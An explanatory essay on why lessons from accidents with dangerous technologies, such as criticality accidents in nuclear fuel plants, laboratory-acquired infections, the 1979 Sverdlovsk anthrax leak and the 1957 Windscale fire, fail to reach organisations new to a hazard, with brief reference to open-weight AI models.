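# Why lessons from dangerous technology failures fail to reach new entrants

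## New entrants, accidents and the steps by which a lesson travels

People and organisations that take up a dangerous technology often have the same kinds of accident that others have already had, investigated and sometimes described in print. Nuclear fuel processing is a well-documented case. A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction in uranium or plutonium, which can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation. Between 1953 and 1997, processing plants in Russia, the United States and Britain had 21. Japan had its first in September 1999, at Tokaimura.

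*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) is the source of that count, and it was almost ready for the printer when the Japanese accident happened. It was the third version of a work that William Stratton of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, first wrote in 1967. Thirteen of the 21 accidents were Russian, and hardly any account of those was generally available before 2000. The 1989 version described the other eight, seven American and one British. The contrast of 21 with one therefore overstates what Japanese engineers could have read, but eight published accidents is still a lot, and all eight happened in liquids, as the Japanese one did.

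A chain reaction starts when a nucleus absorbs a neutron, splits and releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Chain reaction*, the reaction sustains itself when the number of neutrons released equals or exceeds the number that escape or are absorbed by other material. The shape of a vessel matters because it affects how many neutrons escape. A tall, thin vessel has a lot of surface for its volume and loses many neutrons through it. The same liquid loses fewer in a wide tank, where the reaction may start. The reaction can kill without an explosion. None of the 22 accidents damaged equipment, but nine people died and three survivors lost limbs.

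Laboratories that handle germs work at a biosafety level (BSL), a grade of containment from 1, for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for deadly ones with few treatments. At BSL-4, staff wear sealed suits or work through sealed cabinets. In artificial intelligence, an open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of such models and the rules that govern them, stresses that developers cannot recall one after release and that users can get round its built-in safeguards, for instance by training it further. A developer who finds a fault after release can correct the next version but not the copies that people already have, whereas a factory can replace a badly shaped tank after an accident.

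### Who counts as a new entrant

A new entrant is a person, organisation or state handling a hazard for the first time. A lesson is a finding from an accident or near miss that would make another less likely if someone acted on it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses matter because they have much the same causes as accidents, and only the presence or absence of some defence or recovery determines which occurs (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013, *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*).

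A fuel plant at Novosibirsk had a warning of this sort in 1996. Staff opened a collecting vessel and found 5.5 kilograms of a solid deposit containing uranium, which had built up over more than ten years. They dissolved it, but nobody searched the pipes or the two storage tanks further along, because the safety rules for those parts did not require checks for build-up. In May 1997 the uranium in the tanks started a chain reaction six times in just over a day. Nobody received a serious radiation dose.

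New entrants come in three kinds, each lacking different things. One is the new organisation. In March 1964 a plant opened at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, to recover uranium from scrap. Its designers expected a cleaning solvent to last at least six months, but it lasted about a week. Staff improvised a way to wash the uranium out of it, at first by hand in bottles five inches wide and then, to save labour, in a mixing tank eighteen inches wide. On 24 July an operator mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for one of solvent containing little uranium, poured it into the tank and received a dose of radiation that killed him two days later. The regulator had not yet visited the plant. American specialists had been publishing a *Nuclear Safety Guide* since 1957.

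A state new to the technology has to set up a regulator and train staff as well as build the plant, and its rivals may not share what they know. The first accident on the list happened in 1953 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium works. The operators had no training in criticality safety, the building had no criticality alarm, and the only specialist support came from a staff physicist who worked on it part-time.

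An old institution taking up a new hazard is also a new entrant. It is easy to overlook because it has experienced staff, written procedures and a record of safe work, all acquired on something else. The Electrostal plant in Russia had spent about a year converting uranium enriched to 2 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. In October 1965 it switched to 6.5 per cent. Staff cleaned out the whole system first, and because the richer material worried them, they planned an extra filter to keep uranium out of the vacuum equipment. They restarted production before fitting the filter, and an accident happened 12 days later.

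### Five steps

For a lesson to get from one organisation to a newcomer, five things have to happen.

1. Someone records the lesson. This fails when staff keep quiet for fear of blame, or when investigators stop at the broken part and never ask why nobody had maintained it.
2. The organisation that had the accident releases the lesson. This fails when secrecy, legal caution or embarrassment keeps the account inside.
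3. A new entrant judges the lesson relevant. This fails when people read the account and decide that their own equipment or staff are too different for it to apply.
4. The new entrant puts the lesson into practice. This fails when money, time or skill runs short, or when nobody is responsible for the change.
5. The new entrant keeps the lesson. This fails when those who remember the accident leave and their successors drop a precaution whose purpose they cannot see.

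Safety researchers have drawn up several step-by-step models of this kind, and *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, describes some of them. The models typically cover a single organisation, whose staff report an event, analyse it, plan a change, make the change and check whether it worked. Drupsteen and colleagues say that their own model covers only this internal process and that learning from other organisations might need different steps. The obvious differences are that somebody has to release the account and somebody outside the organisation has to accept that it applies to them.

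Losses at successive steps compound. Drupsteen and colleagues tried to measure this by surveying 303 safety professionals in seven Dutch industries. Sixty-five per cent thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60 per cent that it planned remedies well, 51 per cent that it carried them out well and 38 per cent that it evaluated the results well. Multiplying the four shares gives just under 8 per cent, which the researchers treat as the share of available learning that organisations use. By the same arithmetic, perfect investigation alone would raise the total only to about 12 per cent.

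That figure is probably too low. Multiplying the shares assumes that performance at one stage is unrelated to performance at the next, but answers about the different stages were positively correlated. If the same well-run companies did everything well, the figure could be as high as 38 per cent. Even then, the share at the weakest stage would be the upper limit, and work on a stronger stage would not raise it.

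The right remedy therefore depends on the step at which the lesson stopped. Publishing more reports does not help readers who think the reports don't apply to them. The chemical industry has had free public accident databases for decades, yet *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) lists four major accidents between 2013 and 2020 whose lessons were already in public reports. The paper opens with the safety engineer Trevor Kletz's complaint that accidents happen because organisations do not use the knowledge they have. One of the four was the 2013 explosion at West Fertilizer in Texas, where the lessons concerned contamination of ammonium nitrate. Another was a 2016 accident at the German works of BASF, one of the world's largest chemical companies, where the lessons concerned welding and similar hot work.

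Release may not have worked perfectly in those cases. Wood and colleagues also found that the databases classify accidents in incompatible ways, that many reports are available in only one language, and that most give a technical cause ("the pipe broke") without the decisions behind it. These problems can make a public lesson very hard to find, though a better search tool would help only people who are already looking for lessons.

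### Three states that look alike

It is hard to tell from outside why an organisation did not act on a lesson. Hydrogen explosions wrecked buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. According to ESReDA, most American and European plants had for many years been equipped with devices that turn hydrogen back into water before it can explode, but TEPCO, which ran Fukushima, had not installed them. The devices would have been missing whether the engineers had never heard of them, had thought their plant did not need them, or had wanted them but been refused the money.

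New entrants may fail to learn from an accident because they don't know about it, because they think its lesson doesn't apply to them, or because they are unable or unwilling to act on it. Telling them about the accident solves only the first problem. Those who think they are exempt need a reason to believe that the comparison holds, and those who already believe it need money, skill or a regulator that requires them to act.

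Medical researchers have faced the same problem with doctors who do not follow treatment guidelines. Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999), in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, reviewed 120 surveys and sorted the obstacles into knowledge (whether the doctor knows that the guideline exists and what is in it), attitudes (whether he agrees with it and thinks it fits his patients) and behaviour (whether he has the time and staff to follow it). The share of doctors who had not heard of a guideline ranged from 1 per cent to 84 per cent depending on the guideline, so no single obstacle explains the whole pattern. Yet 58 per cent of the surveys tested for only one type of obstacle. A researcher who asks only whether people have read an accident report will tend to conclude that the problem is publicity. In the three surveys that measured both, more doctors were unfamiliar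 with a guideline's content than unaware of its existence, which suggests that having heard of an accident is weak evidence of knowing what caused it.

Investigators usually arrive too late to survey what people knew before an accident, and people questioned afterwards have reasons not to answer candidly. Documents dated before the accident are better evidence. If people did not know about an earlier accident, their training material and correspondence will not mention it. Ignorance is most plausible where the account of the earlier accident was secret or untranslated at the time.

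When people believe that an accident couldn't happen to them, the dismissal is often written down in a risk assessment or a licence. The Tokaimura plant's licence, for example, stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event. ESReDA advises inspectors to listen for "that couldn't happen to us" when no explanation comes with it. This qualification is sensible because the difference between two plants is sometimes real, and an explanation at least gives an outsider something to check.

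When people knew a lesson and did not act on it, the usual evidence is a plan that nobody carried out, such as the extra filter at Electrostal. A clearer example is the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, which had a criticality accident in 1978. The plant's drawings showed an alarm on a feed tank that would have warned of over-diluted solution, but nobody had installed it. A safety analysis had identified the danger of dilution four years before the accident, although it wrongly assumed that a second fault would also have to occur. More detailed evidence is needed to tell whether people were unable or unwilling to act. A budget request that managers turned down suggests unwillingness, while a post that nobody qualified would fill suggests inability.

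The record often contains too little evidence for a verdict. McLaughlin and colleagues call their reading of the causes subjective because their source reports seldom recorded what the operators had been thinking. The verdict can also differ within a single organisation, where operators may never have heard of a hazard that their managers have heard of and dismissed.

### Whether newcomers are really worse

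New entrants may not have a particular problem, although the argument so far assumes that they do. Of the 22 accidents in processing plants, 14 happened at just three sites: seven at Mayak, four at the Siberian Chemical Combine and three at Idaho. Half of all the accidents happened at a site that had already had one. Processing plants also reported no accidents in roughly the first decade of work with significant quantities of fissile material, when everyone was new to it. They then had about one a year in each of the United States and Russia around 1960, and since the mid-1960s the rate has been closer to one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the lack of early accidents to the small scale of the work, and they mention countries that took up fissile material and never had such an accident.

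These counts also do not rule out a higher accident rate among newcomers. A large old site runs more operations for more years than a small new one, so it has more chances of an accident. A fair comparison needs accidents per unit of work, which cannot be calculated from a list of accidents alone.

Experienced institutions that take on a new hazard are also hard to classify. If every change of material or equipment makes an institution a newcomer, almost any accident can be counted as a newcomer's, and the claim becomes impossible to refute. Some accidents clearly did not involve newcomers. In December 1965 a Mayak operator telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 and was mistakenly given the figure for batch 1826, which was about 138 times too low. Other staff had already broken the rules by putting batch 1726 through a furnace meant only for low-uranium residues,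 and the next day's shift loaded it into a vessel, where it started a chain reaction. The works had handled such material for more than a decade, and this was its sixth criticality accident.

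## Laboratory infections that are never reported

A laboratory-acquired infection, meaning one that a person catches through laboratory work, can stay out of the record without anyone hiding it. A radiation alarm can detect a criticality accident in seconds, but no comparable alarm sounds when a germ enters a laboratory worker, and the illness may begin days later and look like something caught at home. Canada confirmed nine such infections between 2016 and 2021. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) reports that in five of them nobody recognised the exposure at the time, and investigators had to work backwards from the illness.

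A worker who notices an accident may keep quiet about it, and an institution that receives a report may file it and tell nobody. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (2025) compared animal handlers' answers to a questionnaire with the official accident reports at Fiocruz, a Brazilian health research foundation. The handlers described 29 accidents, of which 13 (45 per cent) had no official report. Five of the 29 were scratches, but the official reports included no scratches. The 29 also included falls and burns, so the 45 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how often workers fail to report a possible infection.

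### Surveys, pipettes and safety cabinets

Bacteriologists were already collecting these cases by 1915, when the German hygienist Karl Kisskalt published a study of 50 typhoid infections from laboratories, the earliest from 1885. Six of the patients had died. The study gave the route of infection in 23 cases, and 16 of those came from mouth pipetting (sucking liquid up a glass tube). These figures appear in Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*.

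In the United States, the microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and in 1951 reported 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Pike kept adding cases and had 3,921 by 1976. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018) reports that only 2,465 of these, or 63 per cent, had been published. Asking laboratories directly had uncovered nearly 1,500 infections that were missing from the journals.

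Safety cabinets followed in the 1950s. These are ventilated enclosures that keep airborne germs away from the person working at them. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, credit a 1953 paper by the safety specialist Arnold Wedum with defining the main classes of cabinet. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* (2025) dates the cabinet to 1958 and places it after infections were first widely reported, so the surveys probably helped bring it about.

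Mouth pipetting lasted much longer than it should have. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists the explicit identification of its dangers among the advances that came out of the 1973 Asilomar conference, a meeting of biologists held in California 58 years after Kisskalt's paper. Equipment may have changed sooner because an institution can buy a cabinet once but has to break each new worker of the habit.

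### Who has to report, and why people don't

Canada has one of the few national systems for reporting laboratory exposures. Since 2016 every licensed laboratory has had to tell the Public Health Agency without delay about incidents involving germs of risk group 2 or higher. (Risk groups rank germs from 1 to 4, much as biosafety levels rank laboratories.) The laboratory then files a second report on the root causes and what it has changed. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents that year, affecting 132 people. Half of the incident reports arrived within five days. The law does not cover work on raw patient samples such as blood, though the agency strongly recommends reporting those incidents too.

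American employers must report work-related illnesses and injuries, but these may not be investigated. A stricter rule requires laboratories to immediately report any exposure, infection or release involving select agents, which are germs and toxins that the federal government lists as especially dangerous. *Investment in biosafety and biosecurity* (Blacksell, Summermatter and colleagues, 2023) describes both rules and points to reporting laws in Britain and Singapore.

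Most countries require much less. Ross and Harper (2023), in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, found that most do not require accidental breaches to be documented or reported. *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium* (Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2015) found that even Belgium, a wealthy country, had no systematic reporting. *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* (2019) found that Thailand had no national requirement to report and no channel for doing so.

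Unreported infections matter for new entrants because high-containment laboratories are spreading to countries with few rules. Of 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 have no biosafety legislation or compulsory training, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. Sierra Leone got its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory in 2015, with Chinese help, during the Ebola emergency. A foreign partner can supply the building and technical advice, but the host state still has to decide who is told about accidents there.

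Where reporting is required, the person who reports takes the risks, while strangers get most of the benefit. Manheim (2021), in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, surveyed 60 biosafety officers, the staff responsible for safe work with germs. Of these, 97 per cent oversaw laboratories that required reports of at least some exposures, but 63 per cent said the reports did not usually leave the institution. Forty-nine officers agreed that workers had reasons not to report. Among them, 29 mentioned loss of funding, 25 loss of a job and 24 social pressure, while 25 thought the reporting process was too complicated.

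The sample was small and mostly American, and perhaps one in eleven eligible officers replied. Manheim presumes that the laxest laboratories are the least likely to have an officer who answers surveys, so the average laboratory may well be worse than those surveyed.

Governments also have their own reasons not to report laboratory infections. Ross and Harper cite embarrassment and intrusive scrutiny, and say that no country would want to be on a list of disease "hotspots" linked to laboratory breaches. Manheim and Lewis catalogued 71 high-risk events, mostly accidents but including some deliberate releases, and found that most known incidents became known only in retrospect, often because someone else revealed them. An earlier review of medical papers had found three of the 71.

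Near misses are the easiest incidents to leave unrecorded, since nobody falls ill. Only two of Manheim's 60 officers said that the law required records of them. One officer guessed that their institution recorded far fewer than 5 per cent of its near misses, but perhaps more than 95 per cent of those involving the most dangerous germs. Canada collects some reports of such incidents. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reports from 2016 to 2022, including 355 of events that exposed nobody. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, proposed an American database of incidents and near misses modelled on the one for aviation, but many institutions were reluctant to share information.

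The usual proposed remedy is reporting without blame. Employers understandably object that they don't want to keep careless workers. Manheim replies that an employer can penalise silence and still be lenient with people who come forward. That seems right for workers, but it does little to ease an institution's fear for its funding.

### Why the totals are not rates

Two recent reviews have tried to count infections worldwide. Blacksell and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and several databases of infections and outbreaks for reports in English, Chinese or German from January 2000 to September 2021. They kept 94 reports, which described 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections in 250 reports. Three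 more years can hardly account for more than twice as many cases, so most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers searched and what they counted.

As with criticality accidents, a list of cases can't be turned into a rate without knowing how much work was done. Ten infections a year would be a rate of one in a hundred among 1,000 workers, but one in ten thousand among 100,000. Nobody knows how many laboratory workers there are worldwide, or even how many laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts ranging from 43 to 110 even for BSL-4 laboratories, the most conspicuous kind.

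Published infections are also an unrepresentative sample. Of the 309 in Blacksell's review, 238 were American and three were Canadian, but these totals are not rates, so they don't show that American laboratories were far more dangerous than Canadian ones. A single *Salmonella* outbreak, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention traced through teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 states, accounted for 109 of the cases. If nobody had connected those illnesses, the review's worldwide total would have been about a third lower.

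Canada's compulsory reporting system recorded nine confirmed infections in about six years. The review found three Canadian cases in almost 22 years, so at least six are missing from the published literature.

Willemarck and colleagues sent anonymous questionnaires to 206 Belgian institutions, of which 119 replied, and separately to laboratory staff. The survey found 94 laboratory infections between 2007 and 2012. Blacksell and colleagues found 28 in all of Europe over a period almost four times as long. The Belgian survey also counted infections without symptoms, which explains part of the gap but hardly all of it. The Asia-Pacific region has almost 60 per cent of the world's people, but Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell found only 27 published reports from there between 1982 and 2016, 21 of them from high-income countries.

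For the same reason, the fall from Pike's nearly 4,000 infections to 309 does not show how much safer laboratories have become. Pike's total included cases that laboratories disclosed when asked, whereas the modern review relied on cases that were already public. Better equipment and practice may well have reduced infections, but Ross and Harper conclude that the two sets of figures cannot establish a trend.

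Even Canada cannot calculate the rate of exposure incidents per worker. It recorded 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, up from 61.5 the year before, but a licence may cover a handful of people or a large hospital department. Government public health laboratories had 262 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, while private companies averaged about 12 between 2016 and 2023. Companies may be safer, have fewer people at risk under each licence, or report less. Tran and colleagues suggest that greater familiarity with the reporting process, rather than more incidents, may explain part of the overall rise.

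*Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a risk figure. Of 1,058 people in reported exposures between 2016 and 2024, 36 (3.4 per cent) developed a confirmed or suspected infection. This rate may be too high as an estimate for all exposures, because an exposure that nobody notices at the time is reported only if the worker falls ill.

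### What a newcomer can take from the published cases

A new laboratory can still learn a lot about the hazards, and its manager can act on that knowledge, without knowing how often infections occur. Needles and broken glass appear in every review. The Canadian reports for 2024 describe staff who examined cultures on an open bench, outside a safety cabinet, before they knew that the cultures contained a dangerous species. They usually wore gloves and coats but wore masks and eye protection less consistently.

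Causes are harder to learn from. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69 per cent of infections to "procedural errors", a category that ranges from poor training and the wrong protective equipment to sniffing a culture dish. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused the large American outbreak, accounts for 150 of the roughly 214 procedural errors. Among all the other infections, about 41 per cent are attributed to procedural errors. Dhawan and colleagues, with more than twice as many cases, say that most causes are unknown or under-reported. A newcomer therefore learns that people make mistakes, but seldom why they made them or which precautions would have prevented them.

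Large escapes sometimes leave a more specific lesson. Blacksell and colleagues list 16 escapes separately from the 309 infections, including three of the SARS virus in 2003 and 2004. The largest began in 2019 at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, which had used expired disinfectant, a mistake other plants can avoid by checking the expiry date. The city's health commission eventually reported 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock.

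### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Manheim and Lewis put the toll above 100. The city contained Compound 19, a military biological site. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so reporting the accident honestly would have meant admitting that it had violated the treaty.

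*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the story came out. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in October 1979. Early in 1980 it added that there had been an explosion and about a thousand deaths, but later evidence supported neither claim. The Soviet news agency TASS replied in March 1980 with an article headed "A Germ of Lying", which blamed contaminated meat. This cover story was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones.

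American intelligence agencies rejected the Soviet account, but some scientists found it credible. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was sceptical. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat explanation in the United States and called it "completely plausible" there. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. Foreign investigators could not settle the matter because the Soviet authorities would not let them into the city.

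Russian journalists began demanding an investigation in 1990. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region at the time of the outbreak, told President Bush that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused it. He later said the KGB had admitted this. Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993, examined autopsy material and mapped where the victims had been. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* reproduces the summary of the resulting 1994 paper, which found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The paper concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the site. People from the weapons programme later explained that it escaped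 because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

The American account needed correcting too. Because deaths had continued for nearly two months, intelligence analysts assumed that the later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. Studies from the 1950s had already indicated that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, but the investigators had to rediscover those studies.

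Until 1992 a laboratory that trusted the official account would have learned to be careful about meat, when it needed to learn to check that the exhaust filter is in place before starting work. That lesson applies to any laboratory that filters its air, including one doing peaceful research. A false account can be worse for a newcomer than no account, because a reader who has been given a cause has little reason to look for another. The Soviet authorities meanwhile set up a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, whose staff, unlike outsiders, could have heard about the filter from colleagues. In 1998 a general in the Russian defence ministry was still telling a newspaper that professionals simply laughed at the story of an accident.

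## Secrecy and repeated accidents in early nuclear programmes

Early nuclear programmes usually found out about their accidents, because radiation made somebody ill, and they usually investigated them. But the findings often stayed inside the plant, the ministry or the country. In terms of the five steps, these programmes often failed to release lessons they had recorded.

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 criticality accidents. Thirty-eight happened in experiments or research reactors, where staff meant to come close to a chain reaction and usually worked behind shielding or from a distance. The other 22, most of them Russian, happened in processing plants, where nobody meant to start a reaction and people often stood within arm's reach of the tank.

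### Mayak, March 1953

The earliest of the 22 accidents happened on a Sunday at Mayak, in an area where operators stored, mixed and sampled plutonium solution. The area had 15 vessels, seven in a concrete cell and eight in the corridor outside. Under the rules, no vessel could hold more than 500 grams of plutonium, and vessels 2, 4 and 6 in the cell had to stay empty to limit the exchange of neutrons between their neighbours. The plant was producing more solution than the cell could take, so engineers had added the corridor vessels. Operators were also filling vessels 2 and 4, against the rules.

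Two deliveries of solution were due on 15 March. To make room, the shift planned to move the contents of vessels 2 and 4 through a hose into vessel 18 in the corridor, which was empty according to the log. The recorded amounts alone would have put 624 grams of plutonium in vessel 18, well over the limit. But someone had earlier moved five litres from vessel 1 into vessel 18 without recording it, and investigators never found out who. Vessel 18 ended up with 31 litres of solution containing about 848 grams. The investigators later calculated that 30 litres containing 825 grams would have been enough for a chain reaction.

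When one operator disconnected the hose, the solution foamed, gave off gas and heated the vessel. He reconnected the hose, and the two operators sent the liquid back to vessel 4, added water and acid to cool it, and divided it between two other vessels. The reaction did not restart during the transfer because some of the solution had escaped into the vacuum system. Neither operator recognised what had happened, and they decided not to report it. They carried on with the shift and took another 614 grams into vessel 5.

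The accident was discovered because the operator who had stood beside vessel 18 fell ill two days later. He had received about 1,000 rad, ten times his colleague's dose. He lost both legs and lived for another 35 years. If his dose had been too low to make him feel ill, the accident might never have been recorded, even in secret.

### Why the shape of the tank matters

Unlike a limit on the amount of plutonium, a limit on the width of the vessel protects people even when the log is wrong. In a single vessel that is narrow enough, so many neutrons escape through the sides that the solution cannot sustain a chain reaction, however high the operator fills it. A sphere loses the fewest neutrons, so it needs the least material to sustain a chain reaction. The liquid in vessel 18, about 25 centimetres deep and 40 across, was nearly as compact and needed only about 1.2 times as much plutonium as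 a sphere would.

In April 1957 the Mayak works had a second accident, when uranium built up as a crust inside a vessel that operators could not easily inspect. Two months earlier, managers had replaced mechanical cleaning with an acid rinse. One worker died and five others had radiation sickness. Soviet engineers had been calculating safe quantities without directly applicable measurements, so Mayak set up an experiment to make the works safer by measuring them. During this work in January 1958, staff discovered that a shallow layer of uranium solution in a wide tank loses many neutrons only while it stays shallow.

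On 2 January the experimenters had finished a measurement and were draining the tank into small bottles of a safe shape, as the procedure required. This was slow, and when about 58 litres remained, in a layer about 13 centimetres deep and 75 across, three of them unbolted the tank and lifted it to pour out the rest. A layer that flat needs about four times as much uranium as a sphere to sustain a chain reaction. Moving the tank changed the liquid's shape, and their bodies reflected escaping neutrons back into it, which together set off a chain reaction. All three died within a week. A fourth experimenter, standing 2.5 metres away, later went blind, and Mayak closed the programme after the accident.

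American laboratories had been making such measurements for years. Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, was measuring critical amounts of plutonium solution in containers of different shapes by 1951, and Oak Ridge in Tennessee was experimenting with uranium solutions by 1954. Accidents happened during these experiments too, but nobody was seriously hurt. Mayak's staff might still have wanted to test their own tanks if they had had the American figures, but the experiment would have been less urgent.

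American plants, in turn, had no account of the three accidents with wide vessels that had happened at Mayak by June 1958. That month, the first American plant accident happened at Oak Ridge, when uranium solution collected in a 208-litre drum meant for water and exposed seven workers to significant doses.

### How the Russian accidents became public

Los Alamos circulated accounts of its own experimental accidents early on, to discourage repeats. Hugh Paxton, who worked there in the early decades, recalls in a foreword to the review that publishing a fatal plant accident at Los Alamos brought out obscure causes that specialists then had to consider. That experience led William Stratton to compile the 1967 edition. Its plant accidents were all American, since Britain did not have one until 1970. The only Soviet event in the two early editions, from 1953 or 1954, was mistakenly listed as a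 reactor accident. Russian experts later helped to establish that the people concerned had received their radiation in some other way.

In the early 1990s, Russian and American specialists began working together to reconstruct the Russian accidents from original notes and the memories of people who knew about them at first hand. Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak answered questions for an evening after a full day of other business, and for another four hours two evenings later, accepting only a meal each time. The project took nearly eight years. The review appeared in 2000, 47 years after the vessel 18 accident, and was effectively the only account of it that outsiders could read.

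### Did each country learn the same lesson separately?

Soviet plants had nine accidents between 1957 and 1965, and American plants had six between 1958 and 1964. After that the United States had one, in 1978, and Russia had three, in 1968, 1978 and 1997. Accidents rose and fell in the two countries within a few years of each other, although the Soviet accounts were secret and many of the American ones were not. Each country seems to have needed accidents of its own before it changed its plants.

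Rapid expansion could produce some of the same pattern of accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues say that fissile material production and the scale of the work grew greatly in the second decade, without a matching growth in attention to criticality. More tanks and more transfers would have led to more accidents even if each transfer was as safe as before. Expansion explains the rise in accidents well, but it can explain the fall only if the work later shrank. The United States began to cut its production in 1964, so part of the American fall may have nothing to do with learning.

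The Soviet evidence for learning is better because it includes a physical change to the plants. Before the 1953 accident, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes, which managers had chosen to maximise output. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of them with safer ones, which cost money and reduced production. American managers were also paying for safer vessels, measurements and full-time criticality specialists. The reconstructions show no systematic physical difference between accidents in different countries. Expansion probably caused most of the rise in accidents, and what each country learned on its own probably caused much of the fall.

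Publication might not have prevented the second country's accidents. At Los Alamos in December 1958, plutonium collected in a layer of organic solvent floating on a weaker solution in a wide tank, and the resulting chain reaction killed an operator. Plutonium collected in floating solvent again at Windscale, in north-west England, in August 1970. In both tanks the layer was about a fifth as deep as it was wide. The Windscale reaction was much weaker and killed nobody. Stratton's account of the Los Alamos accident had by then been in print in English for three years, and Britain had close nuclear ties to the United States. But the Windscale plant's pipework hid the solvent, so even staff who had read about Los Alamos would have had to suspect that it was there.

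### Windscale, October 1957

Windscale was also the site of a much larger accident, a reactor fire, which raises the question of what an ally loses when it is shut out. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada promised each other "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. By the following May they disagreed about what the phrase meant, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946). Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, was urging Canada to take a firm position.

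That August, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which restricted all data on making weapons, producing fissile material and nuclear power. It also stopped exchanges with other countries on industrial uses. Some contact resumed in 1948 under an informal arrangement, which briefing notes in the US State Department's files describe as a "Modus Vivendi" recorded as the minutes of a meeting. The arrangement covered a limited list of subjects, including health and safety.

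Britain meanwhile built two reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for its first bomb. The reactors, known as piles, were stacks of graphite with uranium fuel in channels running through them. Air cooled them, blowing through the graphite and up chimneys 12 metres across at two tons a second, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy. If the graphite gets warm enough, the atoms fall back into place and release the energy as heat, which warms nearby graphite and can spread the release. This happened unexpectedly at Windscale in 1952. Staff then began releasing the energy deliberately by periodically heating the pile, a process called annealing. They began another anneal of Pile 1 on 7 October 1957. The next morning the graphite seemed to be cooling before the release was complete, so they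 heated it again. On 10 October they found fuel on fire. The cooling air fed the fire and carried radioactive material up the chimney, where filters that the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on caught part of it. Staff put the fire out with water the next day. For about a month, the authorities had milk from nearby farms destroyed.

By 1957, British staff knew that graphite stored energy and had carried out several anneals, but they may have lacked detailed working knowledge. Officials of the UK Atomic Energy Authority told Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, that staff had annealed the pile too quickly, and Bellona found that the safety rules for annealing were improvised and incomplete. The manager of the Pile 1 building told the group that there had probably been basic misunderstandings of the technology, which greater knowledge of American practice at Hanford might have prevented.

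That is one man's hedged opinion, given decades later. Hanford's reactors were also cooled by water, so their operators could not have shown Windscale exactly how to anneal an air-cooled pile. Congress had also loosened the law in 1954, before the fire. An undated memo held by the American regulator, the NRC, discusses proposed agreements with Britain and Canada that would increase cooperation on reactor technology by an order of magnitude. This suggests that the countries had shared little earlier, when Britain was designing and building the piles. American secrecy probably removed one chance of preventing the fire, but the evidence is too thin to say that secrecy caused it.

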